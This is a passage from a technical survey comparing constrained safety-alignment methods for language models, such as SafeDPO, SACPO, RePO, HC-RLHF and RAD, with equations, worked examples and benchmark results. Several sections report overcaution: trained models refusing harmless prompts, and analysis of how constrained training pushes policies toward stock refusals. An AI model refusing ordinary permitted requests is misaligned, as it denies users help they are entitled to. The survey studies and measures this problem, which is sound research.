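$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_+$ is the safer response. In the sample pair, the first run makes the harmful answer 7.4 times as likely as the careful one. The second run, with $\lambda = 0.61$, multiplies the careful answer's relative probability by about 6.3, so the harmful answer ends up 1.2 times as likely as the careful one, the same ratio as in the constrained solution.

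SACPO therefore solves the problem with a budget on average cost if some policy strictly satisfies the constraint, each run reaches its optimum, and $\lambda$ is correct. But SACPO does not find $\lambda$. Wachi and colleagues argue that updating it during training would be slow and unstable because measurements of a language model's safety are noisy. They test a range of values for $\beta/\lambda$ instead, so in practice SACPO uses a fixed weight on safety.

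Their bound on constraint violations is also loose. It includes the factor $\exp(2\epsilon/\beta)$, where $\epsilon$ is the error in the combined scores. With $\beta = 0.1$, which they use in most of their experiments, an error of 0.5 makes this factor about 22,000.

Splitting the training lets the helpfulness and safety data cover different prompts, and it lets developers start from a model that someone else has already trained to be helpful. The two runs can also use different algorithms. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each response, worked well for helpfulness but did much worse than DPO for safety. The order of the runs doesn't matter in theory, and starting with safety usually gave similar results in the experiments, though the results differed noticeably when $\beta/\lambda$ was very small.

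Wachi and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF and used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' responses with the starting model's. They tested helpfulness on 129 benign prompts and safety on 83 red-teaming prompts. They kept the sets separate because they thought early tests on shared prompts had overrated the helpfulness of safe models. SACPO models that used DPO for the safety step beat the Safe RLHF models on both helpfulness and safety. With only 83 safety prompts, however, a win rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

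### SafeDPO: swapping and dropping pairs

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the per-response constraint that Dai and colleagues had relaxed. It enforces the constraint by setting the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity, so these responses have zero probability in the closed-form solution. In the three-response example, the optimal policy refuses 27% of the time, answers carefully 73% of the time, and never gives the harmful answer.

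The theory requires bounded rewards and a reference model that gives safe responses at least some minimum total probability on every prompt. The data need only a helpfulness preference for each pair and a safe/unsafe label for each response. Before training, SafeDPO edits the pairs:

- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap places.
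- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

The loss adds a margin $\Delta$ to DPO:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\pi(x,y_+)-\rho_\pi(x,y_-)\big]-\Delta\,(h_--h_+)\Big)$$

Here $h$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, so the margin applies only when a safe response is paired with an unsafe one.

Annotators will usually have preferred the harmful answer in the sample pair, so SafeDPO swaps the labels and trains the policy to prefer the careful one. At the start of training, the loss is 0.69 without a margin and 10 with $\Delta = 10$, the value Kim and colleagues used in their main experiments. The margin also keeps the pair's weight in the gradient high for much longer. Without it, the weight starts at one half and falls as the careful answer becomes more likely relative to the harmful one. With $\Delta = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight stays above one half until that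 relative probability has grown by a factor of $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$.

The edits can discard much of a dataset. In the first round of Safe RLHF's data, 44% of pairs had two unsafe responses. Only 15% contained one safe and one unsafe response, and SafeDPO learns about safety only from those pairs.

The three methods differ as follows:

| | C-DPO | SACPO | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Average cost within budget | Average cost within budget | Every response safe |
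| Weight on safety | Multiplier, updated each round | Chosen by trial | No multiplier |
| Reward and cost models for training | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| DPO runs | One per round | Two | One |
| Harmful to careful answers at the optimum | 1.2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

### SafeDPO and SACPO against Safe RLHF

Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO and Safe RLHF from the same fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, on about 27,000 entries from PKU-SafeRLHF. They also tested the published SACPO model. The unified Beaver cost model classified 97% of SafeDPO's responses to the test prompts as safe. For versions with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the share ranged from 95.5% to 97.9%. When they removed every pair whose preferred response was unsafe and then ran ordinary DPO, only 50.5% of responses were safe.

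Five people also judged 200 responses from each of three models. XSTest, a separate benchmark, includes 200 dangerous prompts, for which GPT-5.1 was the judge:

| | Safe (human) | Helpful (human) | Harmless on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.0% | 86.8% | not tested |
| DPO on helpfulness | not tested | not tested | 14.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 93.2% | 49.7% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | not tested | not tested | 86.0% |
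| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% | 100% |

The human judges rated SafeDPO and Safe RLHF about equal, so SafeDPO's main advantage in that test is simpler training. On XSTest, SafeDPO was clearly safer, but it refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides that strict safety came "at the cost of conservativeness." SACPO led Safe RLHF by three prompts out of 200, too few to confirm the safety advantage that Wachi and colleagues found.

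The choice of evaluator can reverse the ranking. When the first-round Beaver models scored the responses, Safe RLHF got 10 out of 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO got 1.3. Kim and colleagues attribute this gap to Safe RLHF having been trained against nearly identical models. Its lead disappeared with other evaluators. The same caution applies to C-DPO's results, because the models that labeled its training pairs also scored its responses.

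### Whether the margin is a heuristic

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, call SafeDPO's margin a heuristic because it does not follow from the optimization problem. They derive a margin by subtracting a finite penalty $C$ from the reward of each unsafe response. For any pair, the optimal policy then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{P(y_w\succ y_l)}{P(y_l\succ y_w)}\right)^{1/\beta}e^{-C(h_w-h_l)/\beta}$$

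where $P$ is the probability of each helpfulness judgment. The reference model, the helpfulness data and the safety labels together determine the right side. Training then means adjusting the policy until its ratios match, which statisticians call density-ratio matching. Each way of measuring the mismatch produces a different loss, and the logistic version gives SafeDPO's formula with $C$ in place of $\Delta$. For the sample pair with $C = 10$, the optimal policy gives the harmful answer about one three-thousandth of the careful answer's probability.

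Kim and colleagues reply to the charge with a proof that the margin leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The optimal policy already assigns zero probability to unsafe responses, so a wider margin cannot make them less likely.

Both arguments hold, but for different data. With the original helpfulness labels, $C$ determines how strongly the optimal policy avoids unsafe responses. After the swaps, the optimal policy excludes unsafe responses whatever the margin, and the margin affects only how training reaches that policy. Nguyen and colleagues also swap and drop pairs in practice, because a large $C$ makes training numerically unstable. Their derivation therefore explains the form of the margin, but not how large it should be once developers have edited the data.

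An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows why the swaps matter. They added a margin of 10 to DPO on the original helpfulness labels, which is the logistic BSO loss before any editing. The share of safe responses rose only from 39% to 52%. With that margin, a pair whose preferred response is unsafe starts with a loss of about 0.00005, so the pair has almost no effect on training instead of being reversed. In theory, repeated judgments of the same pair would solve this, because some would favor the safe response and have a large loss. A dataset with one judgment per pair often has no judgment favoring the safe response.

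The version of BSO that Nguyen and colleagues prefer also changes how much each pair counts. In SafeDPO's logistic loss, the margin can at most double a pair's initial weight, while in their loss the weight keeps growing with the margin. They report a better balance of safety and helpfulness on models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. However, Kim and colleagues found that a margin of 50 made SafeDPO less helpful, and they warn that lowering the probability of unsafe responses too much can degrade the model's text. They recommend margins of up to 10.

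### When DPO and RLHF reach different policies

All three methods rely on DPO having the same optimum as RLHF. According to Yang and colleagues, this holds only if every pair satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The optimal policy favors the better response only if the reward gap outweighs any preference the reference model has for the worse one. This condition does not determine whether DPO and RLHF share an optimum.

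In SACPO's second run, for example, the reference model makes the harmful answer 7.4 times as likely, but the safety step offsets only a factor of 6.3, so the pair violates the condition. DPO with Bradley–Terry judgments still reaches the constrained solution.

DPO and RLHF diverge when the same response in a pair always wins, as in C-DPO's relabeled pairs. The divergence is intended for SafeDPO's swapped pairs, because the optimal policy should never give the unsafe response.

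Yang and colleagues also warn that DPO training can get stuck while the worse response is still more likely under the policy. This concern has some basis, but the effect is gradual. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that makes the worse response $e^{20}$ times as likely, a pair's weight in the gradient falls from 50% to 12% by the time the two responses are equally likely. SafeDPO's margin of 10 would keep the weight near 100%. Yang and colleagues' remedy adds a constraint that the policy must make the preferred response more likely than the worse one, regardless of which is more likely under the reference model.

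### Responses outside the data

Safe RLHF samples from the current policy throughout training. If the policy starts giving a new kind of harmful answer, the cost model can score it, and the next update can make it less likely. The DPO loss depends only on the stored responses, so it can be identical for policies that behave very differently. Suppose the reference model gives the careful answer, the harmful answer and everything else a third of the probability each:

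| | Careful answer | Harmful answer | Everything else | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 0.9% | 9.1% | 0.01 |
| Policy B | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 0.01 |

In both policies, the careful answer is 100 times as likely as the harmful one. If "everything else" consists of refusals, policy B is safe but nearly useless. If it includes unlabeled harmful answers, policy B may be more dangerous than the model it started from.

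C-DPO partly addresses this by sampling responses when it updates the multiplier. The samples can reveal that average cost has risen, but C-DPO can respond only by relabeling the same stored pairs. In the sample pair, raising the multiplier beyond two thirds has no further effect. SACPO and SafeDPO do not sample from the policy during training, so developers have to test for such failures afterwards.

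DPO training often moves toward something like policy B. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues attribute this to the dominant influence of rejected responses on the loss. For example, once the careful answer in the sample pair is 100 times as likely as the harmful one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a change in the harmful answer's probability as to an equal change in the careful answer's. Safe and unsafe responses to a prompt also share many words, so lowering the probability of one can lower the other's too.

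Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, tracked this while training Gemma-2. Under both DPO and SafeDPO, the preferred responses became markedly less likely than they had been under the reference model. Their alternative, Suan, has a separate term that discourages either response from drifting:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi(y_-\mid x)}+\tau\right)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_+,\,y_-\}}\log\cosh\left(\frac12\,\rho_\pi(x,y)\right)$$

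The first term compares the two responses' actual probabilities, not their changes from the reference model. Its margin $\tau$ works in the opposite direction to SafeDPO's. With $\tau = 1$, a pair of equally likely responses starts with a weight of 27% instead of 50%, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly have less effect on training. The second term is zero when a response has its original probability and grows as that probability rises or falls. It is 1.26 for policy A and 2.39 for policy B, so Suan's objective favors A even though the DPO loss is the same for both.

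Suan has no cost budget or safety labels, so it is not a constrained method, but it is a useful test of how much of the trouble comes from DPO itself. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained models from eight families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, first on Alpaca's instructions and then on PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared Suan with DPO, SafeDPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), which aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever-growing one. Averaged over the models, DPO and SafeDPO resisted harmful requests well but gave lower-quality answers and refused more harmless requests. IPO maintained answer quality but improved safety only a little. Suan came close to DPO's safety without the loss of quality.

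They also varied $\beta$ on Llama-3.1. At $\beta = 0.01$, DPO's answers deteriorated so badly that its safety score became meaningless. Raising $\beta$ is meant to keep the trained model closer to the reference model, but it did so reliably in Suan and not in DPO or SafeDPO.

The comparison favors Suan somewhat, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings but used the published defaults for the other methods. SafeDPO's default margin of 10 is at the top of the range its authors recommend. Kim and colleagues found that even with no margin, SafeDPO was about as safe and helpful as Safe RLHF, so a smaller margin might have preserved more quality.

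A low training loss is also poor evidence of safety on new prompts. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and measured how much the model's uncertainty about each response depended on the prompt. They split the pairs into two halves by how much this dependence differed between the two responses, then ran ordinary DPO on each half. Training on the half with larger differences produced wider gaps between preferred and rejected responses, which normally counts as success, but the resulting models did worse on separate safety benchmarks. For Mistral-7B, the shortfall was 1.3% on StrongReject, a jailbreak benchmark, and 4% on XSTest.

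## Average safety versus safety on every response

SafeDPO aims to eliminate unsafe responses, whereas Safe RLHF, C-DPO and SACPO only limit the average cost. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example of how a limit on the average can allow an unsafe response. A model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average, −2.5, is within a budget of zero, but the response with a cost of +5 is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation" because the very safe response offsets the unsafe one.

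This example and the earlier one with three responses show the difference between three safety demands:

| Demand | Condition | Two prompts, costs −10 and +5 | Three responses, average cost 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all prompts | $\mathbb{E}_{x,y}[c(x,y)]\le 0$ | met | met |
| Average for each prompt | $\mathbb{E}_{y}[c(x,y)]\le 0$ for every $x$ | violated | met |
| Every response | $c(x,y)\le 0$ for every $x$ and $y$ | violated | violated |

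A limit on the average harm for each prompt would stop easy prompts from compensating for dangerous ones, but it would still let safe responses to a prompt offset harmful ones, as in the three-response example. Peng and colleagues describe their constraint as applying to every prompt, but their definition covers every response. Dai and colleagues relaxed this constraint to an average.

Peng and colleagues also looked for safety compensation during training. They chose three sets of prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was above zero, near zero and below zero, and ran five training runs on each. On the set with an average below zero, nearly half of the model's responses were unsafe at the start, and Safe RLHF did not make it any safer because the model already met the constraint on average cost. At the end of training with Safe RLHF, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128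 were still unsafe, compared with only a few under their method, rectified policy optimization (RePO).

### Penalizing only positive cost

RePO replaces the cost $c$ with its positive part, $c^+=\max(c,0)$. A safe response has a positive part of zero, however low its cost. Since $c^+$ is never negative, its average can be zero only if every response the policy gives is safe. RePO therefore maximizes

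$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\,c^+(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the three-response example, only the harmful answer has a positive cost. With $\lambda=2$, its score drops from 3 to −1, while the refusal and the careful answer keep their scores of 0 and 1. The table compares the resulting policy with the others:

| Policy | Refusal | Careful answer | Harmful answer | Average reward | Average cost |
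|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | 24% | 35% | 41% | 1.59 | 0 |
| Ordinary multiplier of 1.17 | 49% | 42% | 9% | 0.69 | −1.22 |
| Positive cost only, weight 2 | 24% | 67% | 9% | 0.94 | −0.97 |
| Every response safe | 27% | 73% | 0% | 0.73 | −1.27 |

An ordinary multiplier of about 1.17 also reduces the harmful answer's probability to 9%, but it doubles the refusal rate because it rewards lower cost even among safe responses. It adds 2.34 to the refusal's score and only 1.17 to the careful answer's. With a penalty on positive cost alone, the careful answer remains 2.7 times as likely as the refusal, as it was without any constraint.

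The average cost alone doesn't show this difference. Training with an ordinary multiplier of 1 gives an average cost of −0.96, almost the same as RePO's −0.97 in the table, but 16% of the trained model's responses are harmful. The fixed penalty that Pandit and colleagues use also lets safe responses offset harmful ones, because it applies only to the positive part of a batch's average cost. A batch with costs of −10 and +5 would receive no penalty, since its average is −2.5.

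### Why no finite multiplier is enough

The earlier argument for a correct multiplier required some policy with an average cost strictly below the limit. No policy can satisfy that requirement here, because the limit on $c^+$ is zero and its average cannot be negative. In the three-response example, the dual function becomes

$$D(\lambda)=\log\frac{1+e+e^{3-2\lambda}}{3}$$

It falls from 2.07 at $\lambda=0$ to 0.31 at $\lambda=2$, then approaches 0.21 without ever reaching it. No finite multiplier minimizes it.

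Peng and colleagues say that strong duality, meaning the absence of a duality gap, is "very likely to fail" under the strict constraint. In the example, however, there is no gap, because the limit of 0.21 equals the KL-penalized reward of the best fully safe policy, although no finite multiplier attains this value. There could also be a gap with a neural network, because it can represent only some policies.

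The KL penalty is partly responsible, because it keeps the optimal policy from completely ruling out any response that the reference model might give. Without the penalty, any weight above 1 would eliminate the harmful answer, because its score of $3-2\lambda$ would be lower than the careful answer's. With it, a weight of 3.1 reduces the harmful answer to 1%, and a weight of 4.3 reduces it to 0.1%. As the weight grows, the policy approaches the one that Kim and colleagues derive for SafeDPO.

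Peng and colleagues prove that their objective is equivalent to the strict constraint if $\lambda$ can be chosen separately for each policy. The penalty on a policy with any unsafe responses can then grow without limit, so only fully safe policies remain. The proof does not need duality, but it gives no finite value of $\lambda$ to use in training.

### How RePO trains

RePO is a modified version of Safe RLHF's PPO procedure. Each update has five steps:

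1. Sample responses from the current policy and score them with the reward and cost models.
2. Split the batch into safe responses, with costs of zero or less, and unsafe ones.
3. For safe responses, use only the reward objective. For unsafe ones, use the reward objective minus $\lambda$ times the cost objective, divided by $1+\lambda$.
4. Update the policy on the combined batch.
5. Raise $\lambda$ in proportion to the batch's average positive cost, up to a ceiling.

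The split is necessary because PPO uses advantages. A negative cost advantage means only that a response was less harmful than expected, so taking the positive part of the advantage would not separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

The procedure therefore only approximates the objective. An unsafe response that is less harmful than expected has a negative cost advantage, so the cost term makes it more likely. A safe response gets no direct credit for being safe. An exact calculation would give it credit, because the positive part of its cost is zero, which is below the average.

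The penalty weight never decreases because each update adds a multiple of the positive part of the cost, which is never negative. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues started the weight at 1, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a ceiling of 15. If positive cost averaged 5 per response, the weight would reach the ceiling in 28 updates and stay fixed there. Too large a weight does less damage here than in Safe RLHF, because it never makes a refusal score higher than a careful answer that is also safe.

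*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies a similarly strict goal during text generation, without retraining the model. Its method, InferenceGuard, includes a measure of safety in the state that guides generation, so it needs no Lagrange multiplier. In theory, its responses are safe with probability approaching one.

### RePO against Safe RLHF and SACPO

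Peng and colleagues trained two models, Alpaca-7B and a version of Llama3.2-3B fine-tuned on Alpaca's instructions. The first-round Beaver models supplied the scores for training and also evaluated responses to PKU-SafeRLHF's test prompts. GPT-4o then judged responses to 518 prompts, 100 of them from PKU-SafeRLHF and the rest from four other safety datasets:

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o, all prompts) | Safe (GPT-4o, PKU-SafeRLHF) |
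|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | 48% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | 81% |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% | 69% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | 94% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | 37% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | 73% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% | 35% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | 86% |

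RePO has the highest share of safe responses in every column. On Alpaca-7B, its average cost is only slightly lower than Safe RLHF's, but it gives fewer than half as many unsafe responses, as judged by the cost model. Its helpfulness score from the reward model is also 1.01 points above the starting model's, while Safe RLHF's is 0.71 points below.

There is little sign that training against the cost model inflated the safety scores. RePO's scores of 96.08% and 72.03% come from different prompts, so they are not directly comparable. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, GPT-4o judged 94% of RePO's responses safe, which is within sampling error of the cost model's figure. Changing the judge on those prompts lowered Safe RLHF's score by about 10 points and SACPO's by about 12, even though SACPO was not trained against the cost model.

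The other four datasets account for most of the fall. One tests common-sense physical safety, with prompts such as a request for a reason to hold soda in your mouth for an hour to remove plaque. GPT-4o judged only 49% of RePO's responses to that dataset safe. Peng and colleagues did not use the Beaver models on these four datasets because they doubted the scores would be accurate. Evaluating responses with the same model used to score them in training can therefore miss failures on prompts unlike the training data, even if its scores are reliable on familiar ones.

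The choice of prompts also changes the ranking of the other two methods on Alpaca-7B. SACPO beats Safe RLHF over all 518 prompts, but Safe RLHF is ahead on those from PKU-SafeRLHF, whichever judge is used.

The comparison with Safe RLHF does not fully isolate the effect of the positive-cost penalty, although Peng and colleagues treat it as if it does. For Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with the published Safe RLHF and SACPO models, which other groups had trained. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained Safe RLHF themselves but used a policy learning rate two and a half times as high for RePO. None of the five prompt sets was designed to measure over-refusal, so the results don't show whether RePO avoids unnecessary refusals as it does in the three-response example.

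### HC-RLHF: confidence in the average

Even a limit on average cost is hard to verify, because a model can appear to meet it through luck in sampling. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this with HC-RLHF, which tests the trained model on prompts kept out of training. If the $m$ responses to these prompts have average cost $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, the model passes when

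$$\bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\le b$$

The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on $\delta$, the tolerated chance of error. For $\delta=0.1$ and a large sample, it is about 1.28. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

To make failure less likely, training constrains the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation, instead of the average alone. The Lagrange multiplier then adjusts to this higher figure, much as it would to a lower budget.

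If $\delta=0.1$, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the budget. This guarantee does not mean that 90% of responses are safe. In the three-response example, the optimal policy with an average cost of −0.1 gives the harmful answer 38% of the time. With 4,000 test responses, the safety margin is only 0.03, so this policy would almost certainly pass with a budget of zero.

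The guarantee covers new prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail if users start to phrase harmful requests differently. The t-test is also exact only if the averages are normally distributed, which is approximately true for large samples.

A more serious problem is that the budget of zero has no special meaning, because Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without Safe RLHF's classification terms. The test can certify that the average score is below zero, but not that a score below zero is safe.

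In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and 1,000 training prompts, every model passed the test and none exceeded the budget on a large held-out dataset. This is consistent with the 10% limit, but 30 trials without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Chittepu and colleagues also trained Llama3.2-3B with budgets of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed to meet −9 and −12. With only one run per budget, these results don't show how often either method would fail.

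GPT-4 compared responses from the two methods' Llama3.2-3B models on 100 test prompts. HC-RLHF won 55% of the helpfulness comparisons and lost 30%. For harmlessness, it won 46% and lost 29%. The stricter training constraint may explain the harmlessness gain, since HC-RLHF's safety test does not change the model.

### RAD: limiting the whole cost distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD (risk-sensitive alignment via dominance), which compares the policy's full distribution of costs with the reference model's. The comparison is based on first-order stochastic dominance, which requires that the policy exceed any given cost threshold no more often than the reference model does. Equivalently, the policy's cost must be no higher than the reference model's at any quantile. The 90% quantile, for example, is the cost that 90% of responses do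 not exceed.

Dominance rules out the three-response policy with an average cost of zero, because that policy gives the harmful answer 41% of the time, compared with 33% for the reference model. But it also rules out RePO's policy, which gives the harmful answer 9% of the time. RePO's policy refuses 24% of the time and the reference model refuses 33%, so RePO's policy has the higher cost between the 24% and 33% quantiles. The policy with an ordinary multiplier of 1.17 passes because it refuses more often. Full dominance therefore still favors policies whose safe responses have extra-low costs.

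RAD's training constraint is weaker than dominance. If $Q(u)$ is the cost at quantile $u$ and $w(u)$ is the weight on that quantile, RAD requires

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(u)-Q_\pi(u),\,0\big)\,du\ \ge\ \kappa$$

This sums the improvements over the reference model but ignores the quantiles where the policy is worse. Suppose a policy refuses 60% of the time and gives the harmful answer 40% of the time. With equal weights, the extra refusals produce an improvement of 0.27, so the policy meets a requirement of 0.25 even though harmful answers have become more common.

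Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted average cost falls by at least $\kappa$ if the policy is not worse than the reference model at any quantile. If it is worse at some quantiles, the guaranteed reduction is $\kappa$ minus the size of the deterioration. They report that this deterioration typically approaches zero near the end of training. The comparison pools all prompts, so a policy can become more harmful on one prompt if it becomes safer on others.

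RAD controls the ordinary average when its weights are equal, and other weights emphasize the most harmful responses. One such weighting, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only the costs above a chosen quantile. To train on the quantile comparison, RAD treats it as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the way to turn one distribution into another with the lowest transport cost, and smooths the solution so that it has a gradient.

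In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, Chittepu and colleagues required an improvement of 10 and gave Safe RLHF a budget of −10, since the reference model's average cost was about zero. The training cost model judged responses to BeaverTails test prompts. For a test on unfamiliar prompts, GPT-4o mini compared harmlessness on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests. The table shows averages over three training runs:

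| Method | Safe on BeaverTails | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, one high quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Power and exponential weights give steadily more weight to more harmful responses. With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, as expected, since both then control the average. RAD's gains therefore seem to come from weighting the worst responses more heavily. Some of the differences on HarmBench are small relative to the variation between runs, but power weights are clearly ahead.

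The CVaR model had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a larger share of safe responses. It produced fewer responses with very low costs, which lower the average without preventing harm. It was also less helpful than Safe RLHF according to the reward model, while the power and exponential versions were about equally helpful.

### Chance constraints: limiting the share of failures

A limit on the fraction of failures is easier to interpret than a weighted average of costs. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply such a limit, known as a chance constraint, to supervised fine-tuning. They want to preserve a model's safety when someone fine-tunes it on new data, which may include harmful examples. There are no preference pairs or cost model. Instead, the method uses a fixed set of safe responses and tracks how much less likely each one becomes:

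$$\Delta_i=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)-\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The constraint allows at most a fraction $\alpha$ of these examples to have a drop greater than $\tau$. The main experiments use $\alpha=0.05$ and $\tau=0.1$, so at most 5% of the safe responses may lose more than about a tenth of their original probability.

Entesari and Fazlyab prove that limiting the average drop would not achieve this. For instance, if 10% of examples have a drop of 0.9 and the rest do not change, the average drop is 0.09. This meets an average limit of 0.1, although twice the permitted share of examples has deteriorated badly. This can happen even without safety compensation, which would make the problem worse by letting improvements on some examples cancel deterioration on others.

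Each example's contribution to the failure count jumps from zero to one at the threshold, so the count provides no gradient for training. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with the ramp $\max(1+10(\Delta_i-\tau),\,0)$, which is at least 1 for every failure. If the average of the ramp is at most 5%, the failure rate must be too. The ramp is stricter than the original limit because it keeps rising as the drop grows. If 1% of examples had a drop of 1.1, they would contribute 11% to the average and violate the constraint.

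At each step, the method checks whether the fine-tuning update would move the model too quickly toward a violation. If so, it makes the smallest correction that prevents this. It calculates the correction from the current gradients, so it doesn't need a stored multiplier, which could lag behind the policy.

The guarantee applies to the fixed safety examples and assumes exact gradients. In practice, each update uses only 10 safety examples, so a single failure gives a failure rate of 10%. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer to allow for sampling error.

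They tested the method by fine-tuning three models on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. They then used a moderation classifier to judge responses to 700 harmful prompts. The results for Qwen-3.5-4B include two tasks, classifying the sentiment of text (SST-2) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K):

| Method | Harmful after SST-2 | SST-2 accuracy | Harmful after GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy |
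|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning on the task | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 44.5% | 96.7% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| SafeLoRA | 36.3% | 95.2% | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| Chance constraint | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Two earlier defenses are SafeGrad, which removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety training, and SafeLoRA, which corrects the model's weights after fine-tuning. On sentiment classification, the chance constraint kept the share of harmful responses at its original level with little loss of accuracy. On math, it also kept that share at its original level, and the model learned more than with SafeLoRA but reached less than half the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning.

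Like RAD's constraint, the chance constraint is relative to a reference model, so it can preserve poor safety as well as good. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 78.6% of the test prompts before task fine-tuning and 77.6% after sentiment training with the constraint.

The constraint also applies only to the probabilities of the stored safe responses. As with DPO, a model can keep those probabilities high and still produce new harmful responses. For future work, Entesari and Fazlyab propose constraining a reward model's scores for the trained model's own responses, so that the constraint would follow the model as it changes.

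## Refusal as the cheapest way to meet a safety constraint

A model that refuses every request satisfies limits on both the average cost and the cost of every response, but it is useless. Constrained training rarely produces such a model, though it does push policies toward refusing, because a stock reply such as "I can't help with that" has a low cost on almost any prompt. On a dangerous prompt, its reward is also not much lower than that of other safe replies.

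In the three-response example, the careful answer's combined score of $1+\lambda$ exceeds the refusal's $2\lambda$ only while the multiplier is below 1.

Training can lead the policy to favor refusal first, even when the careful answer scores higher. Methods such as PPO learn from responses that the policy samples, so they reinforce a common response faster than a rare one. Suppose the policy gives the harmful answer 78% of the time, refuses 20% of the time and answers carefully 2% of the time. With a multiplier of 0.9, these responses score 1.2, 1.8 and 1.9, respectively. Ignoring the KL penalty and PPO's clipping, the first gradient step raises the refusal's logit about eight times as much as the careful answer's. The difference is probably larger in a real model, because the same refusal suits thousands of prompts and updates on all of them reinforce the same words, while each prompt needs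 its own careful answer.

Refusal can then spread to harmless prompts, although the objective does little to favor it there. If a useful answer to a harmless prompt has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1, refusing scores higher only when the multiplier exceeds 3. But the network has to distinguish harmless prompts from dangerous ones, and the two often share words. If the training data has too few harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, training won't correct mistaken refusals. Penalizing only positive cost, as RePO does, removes the extra credit for very low costs but doesn't help the network distinguish the prompts.

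### Evasiveness in Anthropic's early models

Anthropic ran into the problem before Safe RLHF existed, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers talked with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each turn. They chose the more helpful reply in ordinary conversations, but in red-teaming conversations they chose the more harmful one and continued from there. The researchers came to believe this difference had made it hard to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to have workers continue from the better reply.

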